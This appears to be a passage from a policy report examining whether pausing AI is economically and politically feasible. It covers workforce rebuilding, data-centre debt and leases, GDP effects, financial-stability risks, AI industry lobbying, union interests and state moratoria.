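An organisation can lose its fallback even if no one forgets how to do the work. Suppose the insurer moves its 600 call-centre agents to other jobs instead of dismissing them and hires no replacements. If 30% of those remaining leave each year, 206 are left after three years and about 20 after nine and a half.

Rebuilding time depends on how many agents remain to train new ones. If each agent can train one recruit per quarter, and recruits can then train others, the workforce doubles every three months. Starting from 206 agents, the insurer would return to 600 in less than five months. Starting from 20, it would take about 15 months, so a year-long pause would end before the insurer was ready. Each year without hiring adds only about seven weeks to the rebuilding time, so no single year looks decisive.

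Dismissing everyone at once also removes the people who could train new agents, unless the insurer can persuade some of them to return. The gradual version is also somewhat optimistic, because agents who spend years in other jobs will forget some of what they knew. In a general pause, other companies would be recruiting at the same time. The Gartner survey cited earlier shows that some companies can rehire after cuts, but not how long rehiring takes when all of them try at once.

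Companies lose old systems more abruptly than they lose people. The insurer might keep its former claims software for two years at little cost, then cancel the licence because nobody has used it. Restoring it could mean buying a new version, moving two years of records into it and testing its security. The Pentagon needed more than six months to change AI suppliers, although several replacements were already on the market. A company that had to restore both its old software and its old workforce could take longer, though most companies would face fewer security reviews.

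The effects of no longer training junior staff can take longest to appear, because a company that stops hiring juniors can rely on its experienced staff until they retire. To rebuild those skills, the company then has to train teachers first, and they may need several years of practice.

### Is dependence growing?

Most of these studies measure dependence at a single moment. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Wu's study, which compares the same months of 2025 and 2026. The ratio of disruption-day releases to normal releases was 0.95 times as high in 2026 as in 2025, which would mean a slightly deeper fall. But the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.69, so dependence could have grown a great deal or largely vanished. Wu made the comparison to check for a problem in the data, since programs released late in the study had less time to be identified as trading programs.

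Comparing Italy's block in 2023 with the outages of 2025 and 2026 does not establish that dependence has risen. Overall output did not fall in Italy, while releases of trading programs later fell by a third. But in Italy, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers of all kinds who had lost one product, whereas Wu studied a small and unusually competitive group. The studies also measured different outcomes, so some of the contrast would probably exist even if nobody had become more dependent.

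Use of AI has grown, so an interruption now affects more people and more of their work. It is less clear whether each user has also become less able to cope without it, and the answer may differ between occupations. The support agents got better at working without it, while the students who practised with a chatbot got worse. To see a trend, researchers would have to interrupt the same people at the same tasks several years apart, and nobody appears to have done that.

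## Would a pause cause a recession or a financial crisis?

No interruption so far has been large enough to show up in a country's total output, but a general pause could be. It could reduce what companies produce, because work that depends on AI would be lost. It could also reduce spending, because companies might stop building and equipping data centres and shareholders might have smaller gains to spend. If AI companies then couldn't repay their loans, lenders might lend less.

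These losses don't necessarily grow together. The loss of demand depends on how much companies are spending on AI when the pause begins, the loss of supply on how much work relies on AI by then, and the loss to lenders on how much debt is outstanding. If construction slows before a pause, the pause will remove less demand, but the debts and the reliance on AI will remain.

### How much of the money is already spent?

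Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus, which uses as much electricity as about 850,000 American households, costs about $41 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that goes on chips and other computing equipment. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The American buildout would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. For comparison, the paper's March draft gives 2.4% for American railways between 1865 and 1890 and 0.8% for the telecoms boom of 1996 to 2003.

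Most of this buildout is still only planned. The five companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.2 trillion, or 12% of the eight-year total. The comparison is rough, because their spending includes foreign sites and things unrelated to AI, and other companies build data centres too. Plans can also change quickly. In the March draft, the buildout's projected cost was 2.8% of GDP a year, well below the September figure. In 2025, Brandsaas and Garcia of the Federal Reserve and their colleagues forecast that data-centre investment in 2027 would be between $360 billion and $930 billion, depending on how many new projects companies planned in the meantime.

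Companies have promised some of the money but not yet spent it. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as the debt the companies have already issued, and it is not a forecast of losses.

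A company that has signed a binding order for chips may have to pay for them even if a pause makes them useless, so for the company the money is effectively sunk. Society loses less if the chips haven't been made yet, because the factory can still make something else. Binding orders therefore strengthen companies' opposition to a pause more than they raise its cost to society.

### Who loses if the tenants stop paying?

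Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, cited in the March draft, expected hyperscalers to need $2.9 trillion for computing between 2025 and 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. The outside money included about $800 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and about $200 billion of corporate debt.

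Companies have borrowed faster than that. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

Meta's Hyperion campus is an example of such financing. It has a capacity of about 2 gigawatts and costs around $30 billion, close to what Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply for the buildings and power supply without the chips. Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own a project and owe its debts.

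Meta will rent the whole campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but the owners would then put the site up for sale, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Suppose Meta left when the joint venture's debt and the guaranteed minimum were both $20 billion, and a long pause had reduced the sale price to $8 billion. Meta would pay the missing $12 billion and the lenders would lose nothing. If Meta could not pay, the owners would lose their whole stake and the lenders would lose up to $12 billion.

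Hyperion's lenders are therefore relying mainly on Meta, which also earns money from advertising, though a pause that also covered its ad-selection algorithms would hurt that business too. But investors in Meta cannot easily see how much it has committed to pay. American accounting rules let it leave both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it is certain to owe one or the other. According to the credit rating agency Moody's, hyperscalers had lease commitments of about $970 billion, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

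Tenants normally owe rent whether or not they use a building, so a one-year deployment pause would hurt lenders only where tenants or operators ran out of cash, which smaller operators are more likely to do. Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt to cover 70 to 80% of the cost of many data centre buildings. Suppose an operator has data centres worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion at 8% interest. During a year without revenue, it would owe $640 million in interest. If its lenders trust that the pause will end on time, they may let it pay a few months late. If they don't, they may seize the data centres and try to sell them while nobody is allowed to use them for AI, which could lose them several billion dollars.

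Some of the risk stays within the industry because chip makers lend to the companies that buy their chips. Finance professors disagree about whether this makes the economy safer. On the expert panel in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (October 2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford said such arrangements increase fragility. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought they kept losses away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain, but pointed out that such lending is small compared with the cash Nvidia earns.

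Harvey's point is less reassuring in a pause than in an ordinary downturn, because a construction moratorium or a long deployment pause would reduce Nvidia's sales just as its customers were struggling to repay it. John Cochrane of Stanford, who rejected the idea that AI concentrates too much risk, argued that the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once. A halt to all use of AI would do that, though the failure of a few AI companies might not.

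The Bank of England is more worried about how losses could spread. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes stress in one area more likely to reach others. It also says financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers. The Bank is concerned there about cyberattacks and technical failures, but a halt to all AI use could also disrupt many financial firms at once.

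International institutions have published milder assessments. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. In an opinion article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2026), Marcello Estevão asked whether the boom was a short-lived bubble or the start of lasting productivity growth. All of these assessments concern the chance that AI earns less than investors expect. In a pause, revenue would instead stop suddenly, but with a promise that it would return.

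### Does the American economy depend on building data centres?

"We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School. An often-repeated calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman seems to support this. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025).

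Furman later estimated a much smaller role for the buildout. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used FRB/US, an economic model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to simulate the economy without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and on computers and communications equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. In the simulation, this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend, brought the effects to about 0.6% and 0.3 points.

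Imports explain most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports. Furman assumed that companies import 75% of what they buy for the buildout, which leaves American production worth about 0.3% of GDP. The total effect in the simulation is roughly the same, so other effects, such as higher interest rates that discourage house building, must have roughly offset the extra spending by people who earn money from the buildout.

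The latest official figures fit this account. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports a first estimate that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) reports that, after revisions, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour and materials.

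Other estimates are higher. Soto, Thieu and Allen calculated in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that AI-related investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put the contribution to recent growth at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

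Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates subtract imports and others don't, and because some count software and research that companies would have paid for without AI. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute adjusts for this spending in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* by comparing recent investment with its earlier trend. Investment in the categories most closely linked to AI added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 0.4 points a year between 2007 and 2019. Only the difference, about 0.35 points, can plausibly be attributed to the AI boom, and that is before subtracting imports.

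A share of growth also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The 92% figure was so high partly because the rest of the economy was barely growing. Furman warned at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what AI contributed.

There are signs that AI has displaced other investment. Furman reports that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22% and office construction by 13%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites widespread reports that other businesses cannot find construction workers. If data centres caused the decline, some of this work would return during a moratorium on building them. However, Bivens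 blames weak investment outside AI on tariffs and uncertain policy, which a moratorium would not remove.

### What if the boom suddenly ended?

In the FRB/US model, booms and busts have almost symmetric effects. Furman's simulation suggests that if the buildout ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. An economy growing at 2 or 3% a year could slow by that much without a recession.

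The FRB/US model may understate the economic harm from a pause. In *What If?*, which describes the simulations in more detail, Furman warns that the model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. These weaknesses are serious when predicting the effects of a sudden halt.

Bivens did a simpler calculation for share prices. American households owned about $40 trillion of shares, at prices around 40 times companies' yearly earnings. If prices fell to 30 times earnings, households would lose about $10 trillion. People typically cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thought this drop and a collapse in AI investment could together approach 1% of GDP, which might be enough to cause a recession if it happened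 quickly.

Bivens saw little sign that debt would make this worse. When technology shares crashed in 2000 and 2001, shareholders lost money but few lenders failed, because companies had raised money mainly by selling shares. In 2008, many lenders failed because borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. But Bivens' data end in 2025, when companies could still pay for most AI investment out of their profits. The five hyperscalers' spending has since overtaken their cash flow, so AI now looks somewhat more like a boom financed by debt.

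The economy's dependence on this spending could also grow. If spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP above trend that Furman expects by the end of 2026, it will be raising GDP by about 0.45% at the end of 2028. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect by then will be about 0.7%, more than twice what it was in the third quarter of 2026. This is a reason to expect a later construction moratorium to cost more, but only while companies keep increasing their spending.

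### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Share prices recently fell after a threat of restrictions. On 5 November 2026, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.4%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its peak.

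The election was one of several causes. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, also mentioned higher interest rates, tighter financing and doubts about whether AI would repay its cost. AI shares had been falling for weeks, and shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had dropped by at least half since early October.

Shares in companies that depended on new construction fell much further than shares in companies that already had plenty of capacity. When the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9% during the day, Amazon had lost 2.5% and Alphabet 2%, while Nvidia had lost 9%, CoreWeave 12% and three smaller data-centre operators more than 14% each. This is the expected pattern for a construction moratorium, which hurts companies that sell to builders but protects existing data centres from new competition. A deployment pause would probably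 produce a different pattern, because the hyperscalers' own data centres would lose revenue too.

The Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value that day. Even if American households had borne the whole loss and it had lasted, Bivens' figure of two cents per dollar implies that their consumption would have fallen by only $40 billion, about 0.1% of GDP.

Credit became more expensive for the weakest borrowers. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record, and Microsoft was reportedly tightening its oversight of some projects that smaller companies were building for it. But three weeks later, the Bank of England reviewed the period since July and found that spillovers between markets had been limited and the British financial system had been resilient. It still expected hyperscalers to borrow a record amount that year.

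The effect on construction will take longer to appear. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies expected to add in the United States in 2028. The government had not published fourth-quarter investment figures by early December, so it is too soon to tell whether companies cut their spending. Markets absorbed a large fall in AI shares in November, but this does not show how they would cope if revenue stopped.

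### How the effects differ between pauses

| Measure | Demand | Supply | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | Falls gradually as builders finish current projects | Existing AI keeps running, but computing becomes scarcer | Developers of unfinished projects may default |
| Training pause | Falls mainly if share prices drop or companies cancel data centres | Existing AI keeps running without improving | Developers that depend on new funding are most exposed |
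| Halt to new uses | Spending on adoption falls | Existing uses continue | Operators that built for new customers earn less |
| Halt to all use | Share prices and construction fall sharply, while some companies hire staff to replace AI | Falls at once | Operators lose revenue but still owe rent and interest |

A construction moratorium would remove the part of the buildout that adds most to American demand. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for buildings and power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Furman assumes that about 10% of construction spending and close to 90% of computer spending goes to imports. By those figures, constructing the campus creates about $2.3 billion of American demand, and equipping it creates only about $0.6 billion. Foreign chip and server makers would lose more sales than American companies.

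The loss would be gradual if the moratorium allowed existing projects to continue. According to the March draft, 36 gigawatts of American data centres were under construction. At $41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost almost $1.5 trillion to build and equip, compared with current spending of about $840 billion a year. Companies have already spent some of that money, but the remaining work could still keep builders busy for some time.

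A training pause could do most of its economic damage through the stock market, because share prices reflect hopes for better models. Furman's figures imply that GDP would be about 0.3% lower if a pause erased the gains in AI shares but companies kept building data centres. They might not, since some of the new data centres are meant for training. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit ratings and obtained much of their computing through hyperscalers with stronger finances. If investors stopped funding such developers during a training pause, the hyperscalers could lose some of their largest customers.

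Neither Furman nor Bivens estimates what would happen if AI already in use were switched off. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American companies used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, and that its effects on employment and productivity were still small. This suggests the country would lose little output if companies could return to their old methods. But when a company can no longer do that, as with the hypothetical insurer, stopping can cost it more than AI was saving.

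A halt to all use could lower output without raising unemployment as much as an ordinary recession does. The insurer would need to hire hundreds of agents, and other companies would also be hiring. But employees of data-centre builders and AI companies would lose work at the same time, and few of them could immediately take jobs answering insurance calls.

### What central banks and governments could offset

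Central banks can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, and in late 2026 the Federal Reserve would have some room to do so. Furman describes a US economy at full employment with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, and estimates that the AI boom had raised its main interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. If a construction moratorium reduced demand, the Federal Reserve could let rates fall again. Lower rates would especially help house building, which could employ some of the workers who had been building for AI.

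Less building could also ease inflation. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were enough to raise overall inflation. Companies' costs can also rise during the early dip of the productivity J-curve, according to the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). A halt to new uses would postpone those costs along with the later gains.

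Interest rate cuts would help much less if a pause halted all AI use. The insurer's costs would rise and it would settle fewer claims, whatever the interest rate. If many companies were in that position, output would fall while prices rose. A central bank that cut rates to protect jobs would then risk making inflation worse.

Central banks could do more to stop a temporary loss of revenue from causing widespread defaults. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has kept an extra capital requirement for banks at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). It can lower this requirement in a crisis so that banks keep lending. But this does little for data centres that owe money to private credit funds and bondholders. A closer precedent for them may be the facility the Federal Reserve set up in 2008 to buy companies'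 short-term debt. Bivens considers that facility a good way to provide cash broadly without rescuing particular firms.

Emergency loans work best when the borrower will soon be able to repay. They could help a financially sound data-centre operator survive a pause of six or twelve months. If the pause had no clear end, or if the operator had been losing money before it began, the central bank would take on losses that investors had agreed to bear. Companies that expected such help might also borrow more beforehand, much as investors in the German power companies had counted on compensation.

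Governments could support household spending. Bivens recommends higher unemployment benefits, food assistance and payments to families with children in any recession that follows an AI bust. Such help would also suit a pause, because it goes to people who have lost income and does not require rescuing AI companies. But paying for it has become harder. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is making governments less able to respond to shocks, and interest rates on government bonds in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades.

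## Does the AI industry become too strong to restrain?

A government that could afford a pause might still fail to get one through its legislature if data-centre owners, their customers and the people who build for them organised against it. Their influence may also grow with the industry.

### A race between learning and lobbying

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers and a growing interest group. Policymakers could set the right rules for a familiar technology while the industry was still small, but they don't yet know what the right rules for AI are. As in Gans's model, they have to let the industry grow to learn about its harms. But growth brings the industry political influence, and by the time policymakers know which uses to stop, the industry may be able to block the restrictions. Gans takes society's ability to reverse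 adoption as given, whereas in Callander's account it declines as the industry grows.

Slowing the AI industry's growth doesn't necessarily make it easier to restrain. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the industry could block new rules once its sales reached $200 billion a year, but policymakers would understand AI's harms only once sales reached $300 billion. Policymakers would then be too late however slowly the industry grew, because slower growth would delay both events. They could act in time only if they learned more from a smaller industry, for example through trials and compulsory reporting of failures, or if each dollar of sales brought the industry less influence. Slower growth does help with harms that take years to appear however many people use AI, since policymakers may then see them before the industry is strong enough to block new rules.

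Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that the weight of organised groups predicts political outcomes better than opinion polls do. A group's influence depends on four things:

- numbers, or how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain
- message, or how much sympathy the public has for it
- money
- coverage, or whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count

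Commercial success doesn't automatically bring all four. A company with enormous profits and few employees has money but not numbers.

Callander proposes two ways to weaken the link between commercial success and influence. First, legislators could hand AI regulation to an independent agency early on, so that the industry would later need a large majority in the legislature to take the agency's powers away. Because the industry might capture such an agency, Callander suggests creating a new one for AI, or at least deciding in advance which existing agency is responsible, so that companies can't look for the friendliest one. Second, regulation could keep the sources of influence in separate companies, for example by separating the businesses with the most money from those that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. Companies with conflicting interests would then lobby against one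 another, and in doing so might reveal what they know about the technology's dangers.

This argument has no formal model or statistical test behind it. Callander is alarmed by the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which was the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections. The 2026 elections allow a rough check on both the cryptocurrency and AI industries.

### What the industry's money bought

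A few years ago, AI companies and their investors played little part in campaign finance. In the 2026 campaign, AI super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates) spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another main donor. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and favors stronger safeguards, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South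 Carolina*.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

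In November, the most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by AI or crypto money lost nine of the twelve such competitive races that had a result by the next morning.

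Most of the losing money came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) recounts that the industry's main super PAC had claimed credit for removing Sherrod Brown from the Senate in 2024, but Brown won a seat back in 2026 despite the $64 million. Callander's example therefore looks less alarming two years later.

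These defeats are weak evidence that the AI industry lacks influence. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress, so they might have lost anyway. The AI groups also made little effort to win close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could not change the result but could earn the winner's goodwill. The group also finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Even so, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

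Lobbying attracts less attention than elections but may achieve more. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, finds that the number of companies lobbying the US government on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on immigration stayed about the same. But the chapter combines science, computing and manufacturing in its "AI-related" category and counts a company again for each additional issue it lobbies on, so some of the increase may have little to do with AI.

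The industry has had mixed success in trying to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In November 2026, Leading the Future still had a national rulebook among its goals.

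A federal law barring states from regulating AI use could hinder a later pause even if the industry had become unpopular by then. Opponents would have to win in Congress instead of in whichever state was most worried. The law might do less to protect data centres from moratoria, because states and towns usually impose those through their powers over land use and the environment.

### Who earns a living from the buildout?

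Construction unions have brought the AI industry some of the voter support it lacks. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation representing more than 3 million workers, is among the strongest supporters of data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. An apprentice told Labor Notes that data centres make up 60% of the work of one electricians' union branch in Columbus, Ohio (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026).

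Union opposition helped defeat state bills regulating data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, and unions in Virginia have resisted attempts to cut the industry's tax incentives. In September 2026 AI companies and unions formed a joint group to work with governments on data centre standards (Nichols, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, 2026). OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank were among the founders of the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking data centres (Cawley, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, 2026).

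Contractors have a similar interest. When New York stopped issuing some data-centre permits in July, they protested that the order would discourage builders, according to Thibault's *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (2026).

Pensions give workers another reason to support construction. In *The time is now to embrace data centers*, Hutsell (2026) tells members of the boilermakers' union that work on data centres and their power plants will benefit their pension, annuity and health funds as well as their pay. Employers typically pay into such funds for each hour worked, so the benefit depends on continued building. A pension fund that owns shares in AI companies or lends to data centres depends instead on the finished data centres continuing to make money.

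The same distinction limits how much construction unions would help the industry resist a deployment pause. Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. Electricians who finish one need another project, which might be a factory or a hospital. They have a strong reason to oppose a construction moratorium, but a halt to AI use would hurt them mainly by stopping orders for new data centres. If the buildout slowed for other reasons, the industry would lose many of these allies even though it had more data centres than ever.

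Unions also disagree with one another. In April, about six leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for a moratorium on data-centre construction. The professors' association AAUP supports one too. Even the building trades attach conditions to their support for projects. In January, their federation, NABTU (2026), backed a Senate bill that would set labour standards for data-centre construction.

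### Companies that can no longer leave

Research on foreign investment describes a mechanism that works against Callander's. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can threaten to go to another country, so the government offers low taxes. Afterwards the company cannot move the mine, so the government can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in the 1970s, because the original deal becomes obsolete once the company has sunk its money.

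The World Bank chapter applies the idea to data centres and chip factories, which require large investments in fixed locations. Once a company has built one, the host government can raise a tax rate it had promised to keep low, renegotiate access to land or power, require the company to store data locally or, in extreme cases, seize the facility. *AI’s Political Impact* treats this mainly as a danger for developing countries, because companies that expect such treatment will invest less or demand higher returns. It gives no example of a government doing this to a data centre.

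Suppose a data centre would earn $1.5 billion a year above its running costs in one state and $1.4 billion in the next-best state. Before construction, the first state can charge at most $0.1 billion a year in special taxes, because the company would build in the other state if the taxes were higher. Suppose that after construction the company could move only the chips, which would earn $0.8 billion a year elsewhere after the costs of transport and a new building. The first state could then charge up to $0.7 billion a year. If the company could not move the chips either, the state could take almost all of the $1.5 billion.

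The state loses part of its advantage when the chips wear out or become obsolete. If that happens after six years, the company can install the next generation elsewhere, and the state can then charge only for the advantages of the existing building and grid connection. A mining company may be unable to move its investment for decades.

Other AI assets differ in how easily they can move:

| Asset | Can its owner move it? |
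|---|---|
| Planned data centre | Yes, by choosing another site |
| Finished building and its power supply | No |
| Installed chips | In principle, but operators rarely do |
| Replacement chips | Yes, the owner can install them elsewhere |
| AI model | Yes, by copying it abroad, unless export rules forbid this |
| Customer's redesigned procedures | No, unless the customer moves too |

A country can also use AI without hosting the captive assets. In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist says that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. But a government whose hospitals rent AI from abroad has no facilities to tax or seize, and the hospitals may find it hard to switch. *AI's Political Impact* finds that AI companies can credibly threaten to withdraw from a country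 whose rules they dislike, even if they never state the threat.

A supplier's threat to switch off its AI systems works better against a tax or a safety rule than against a deployment pause, because a government that wants a pause already wants the systems switched off. The government may still worry that the supplier won't come back afterwards, or that new data centres will go to other countries.

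A data centre that cannot be moved is also easier for a state to tax than to halt. Raising its taxes brings in revenue without interrupting service to local customers, whereas a halt would end both the revenue and the service. The obsolescing bargain therefore suggests that governments will find it easier to make demands of AI companies after construction, but not that they will want to close the data centres.

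Texas and Virginia may be early examples of the bargain changing. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of almost $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there in November, campaigned to end the exemption, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). A US senator cannot repeal a state tax break, but the demand came after companies had built many data centres in Texas. In Virginia, the building trades have so far helped companies resist similar changes.

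Callander's mechanism and the obsolescing bargain can therefore operate at the same time. A company that cannot leave has lost one way of resisting a government, so it has more reason to spend on lobbying. Whether its position gets stronger overall depends on how well that spending works and how the public feels about the company.

### The backlash against data centres

Opposition to data centres began in towns and counties. Interconnected (2026), an investor's blog that tracks moratoria, counted 37 in force at the end of March 2026. All were local and most lasted one year, and they were usually imposed over zoning, residents' opposition, and water and energy use. Maine's legislature then passed what would have been the first statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. New York's governor ordered a statewide pause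 in July.

Interconnected attributes the speed of this partly to the structure of American elections. Many districts are safe for one party, so the real contest is the primary, where few people vote and the candidates agree on most things. Opposing a data centre helps a candidate stand out. Local politicians can also keep that promise, because councils control zoning and utility commissioners influence the power supply.

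In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presented it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", but the bill targeted construction. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes a ban on building new data centres and expanding existing ones until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law.

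The bill would change who benefits when Congress does nothing. An industry that can block legislation can now keep building without new rules, but under the moratorium, blocking legislation would keep construction halted. The ban "shall not be lifted" until a new law expressly ends it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies that wanted to build would then need Congress to pass a law, though those the ban shielded from new competitors might be content to wait. The Jacobin article, which opposes moratoria from the left, likewise warns that they would probably increase the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent.

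In *The Data Center Pause We Need* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein and the former government adviser Ron Bloom propose using a pause to negotiate a deal with three parts. Builders would sign agreements with unions on wages, training and strikes before work began. They would also sign enforceable agreements with host communities on matters such as cheaper electricity and water, money for schools and parks, and local hiring. Over time, American manufacturers would supply more of the equipment.

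Such a deal could remove many reasons for opposing data centres, but it would also give more people a reason to keep them. A town that pays for its schools with a data centre's money will be reluctant to see it close, and domestic suppliers would give voters a stake in the industry in districts that now gain little from it. In Callander's terms, the deal would improve the industry's numbers, message and coverage. A pause on those terms could make a later pause harder, though this effect would be weaker if the payments continued during a halt.

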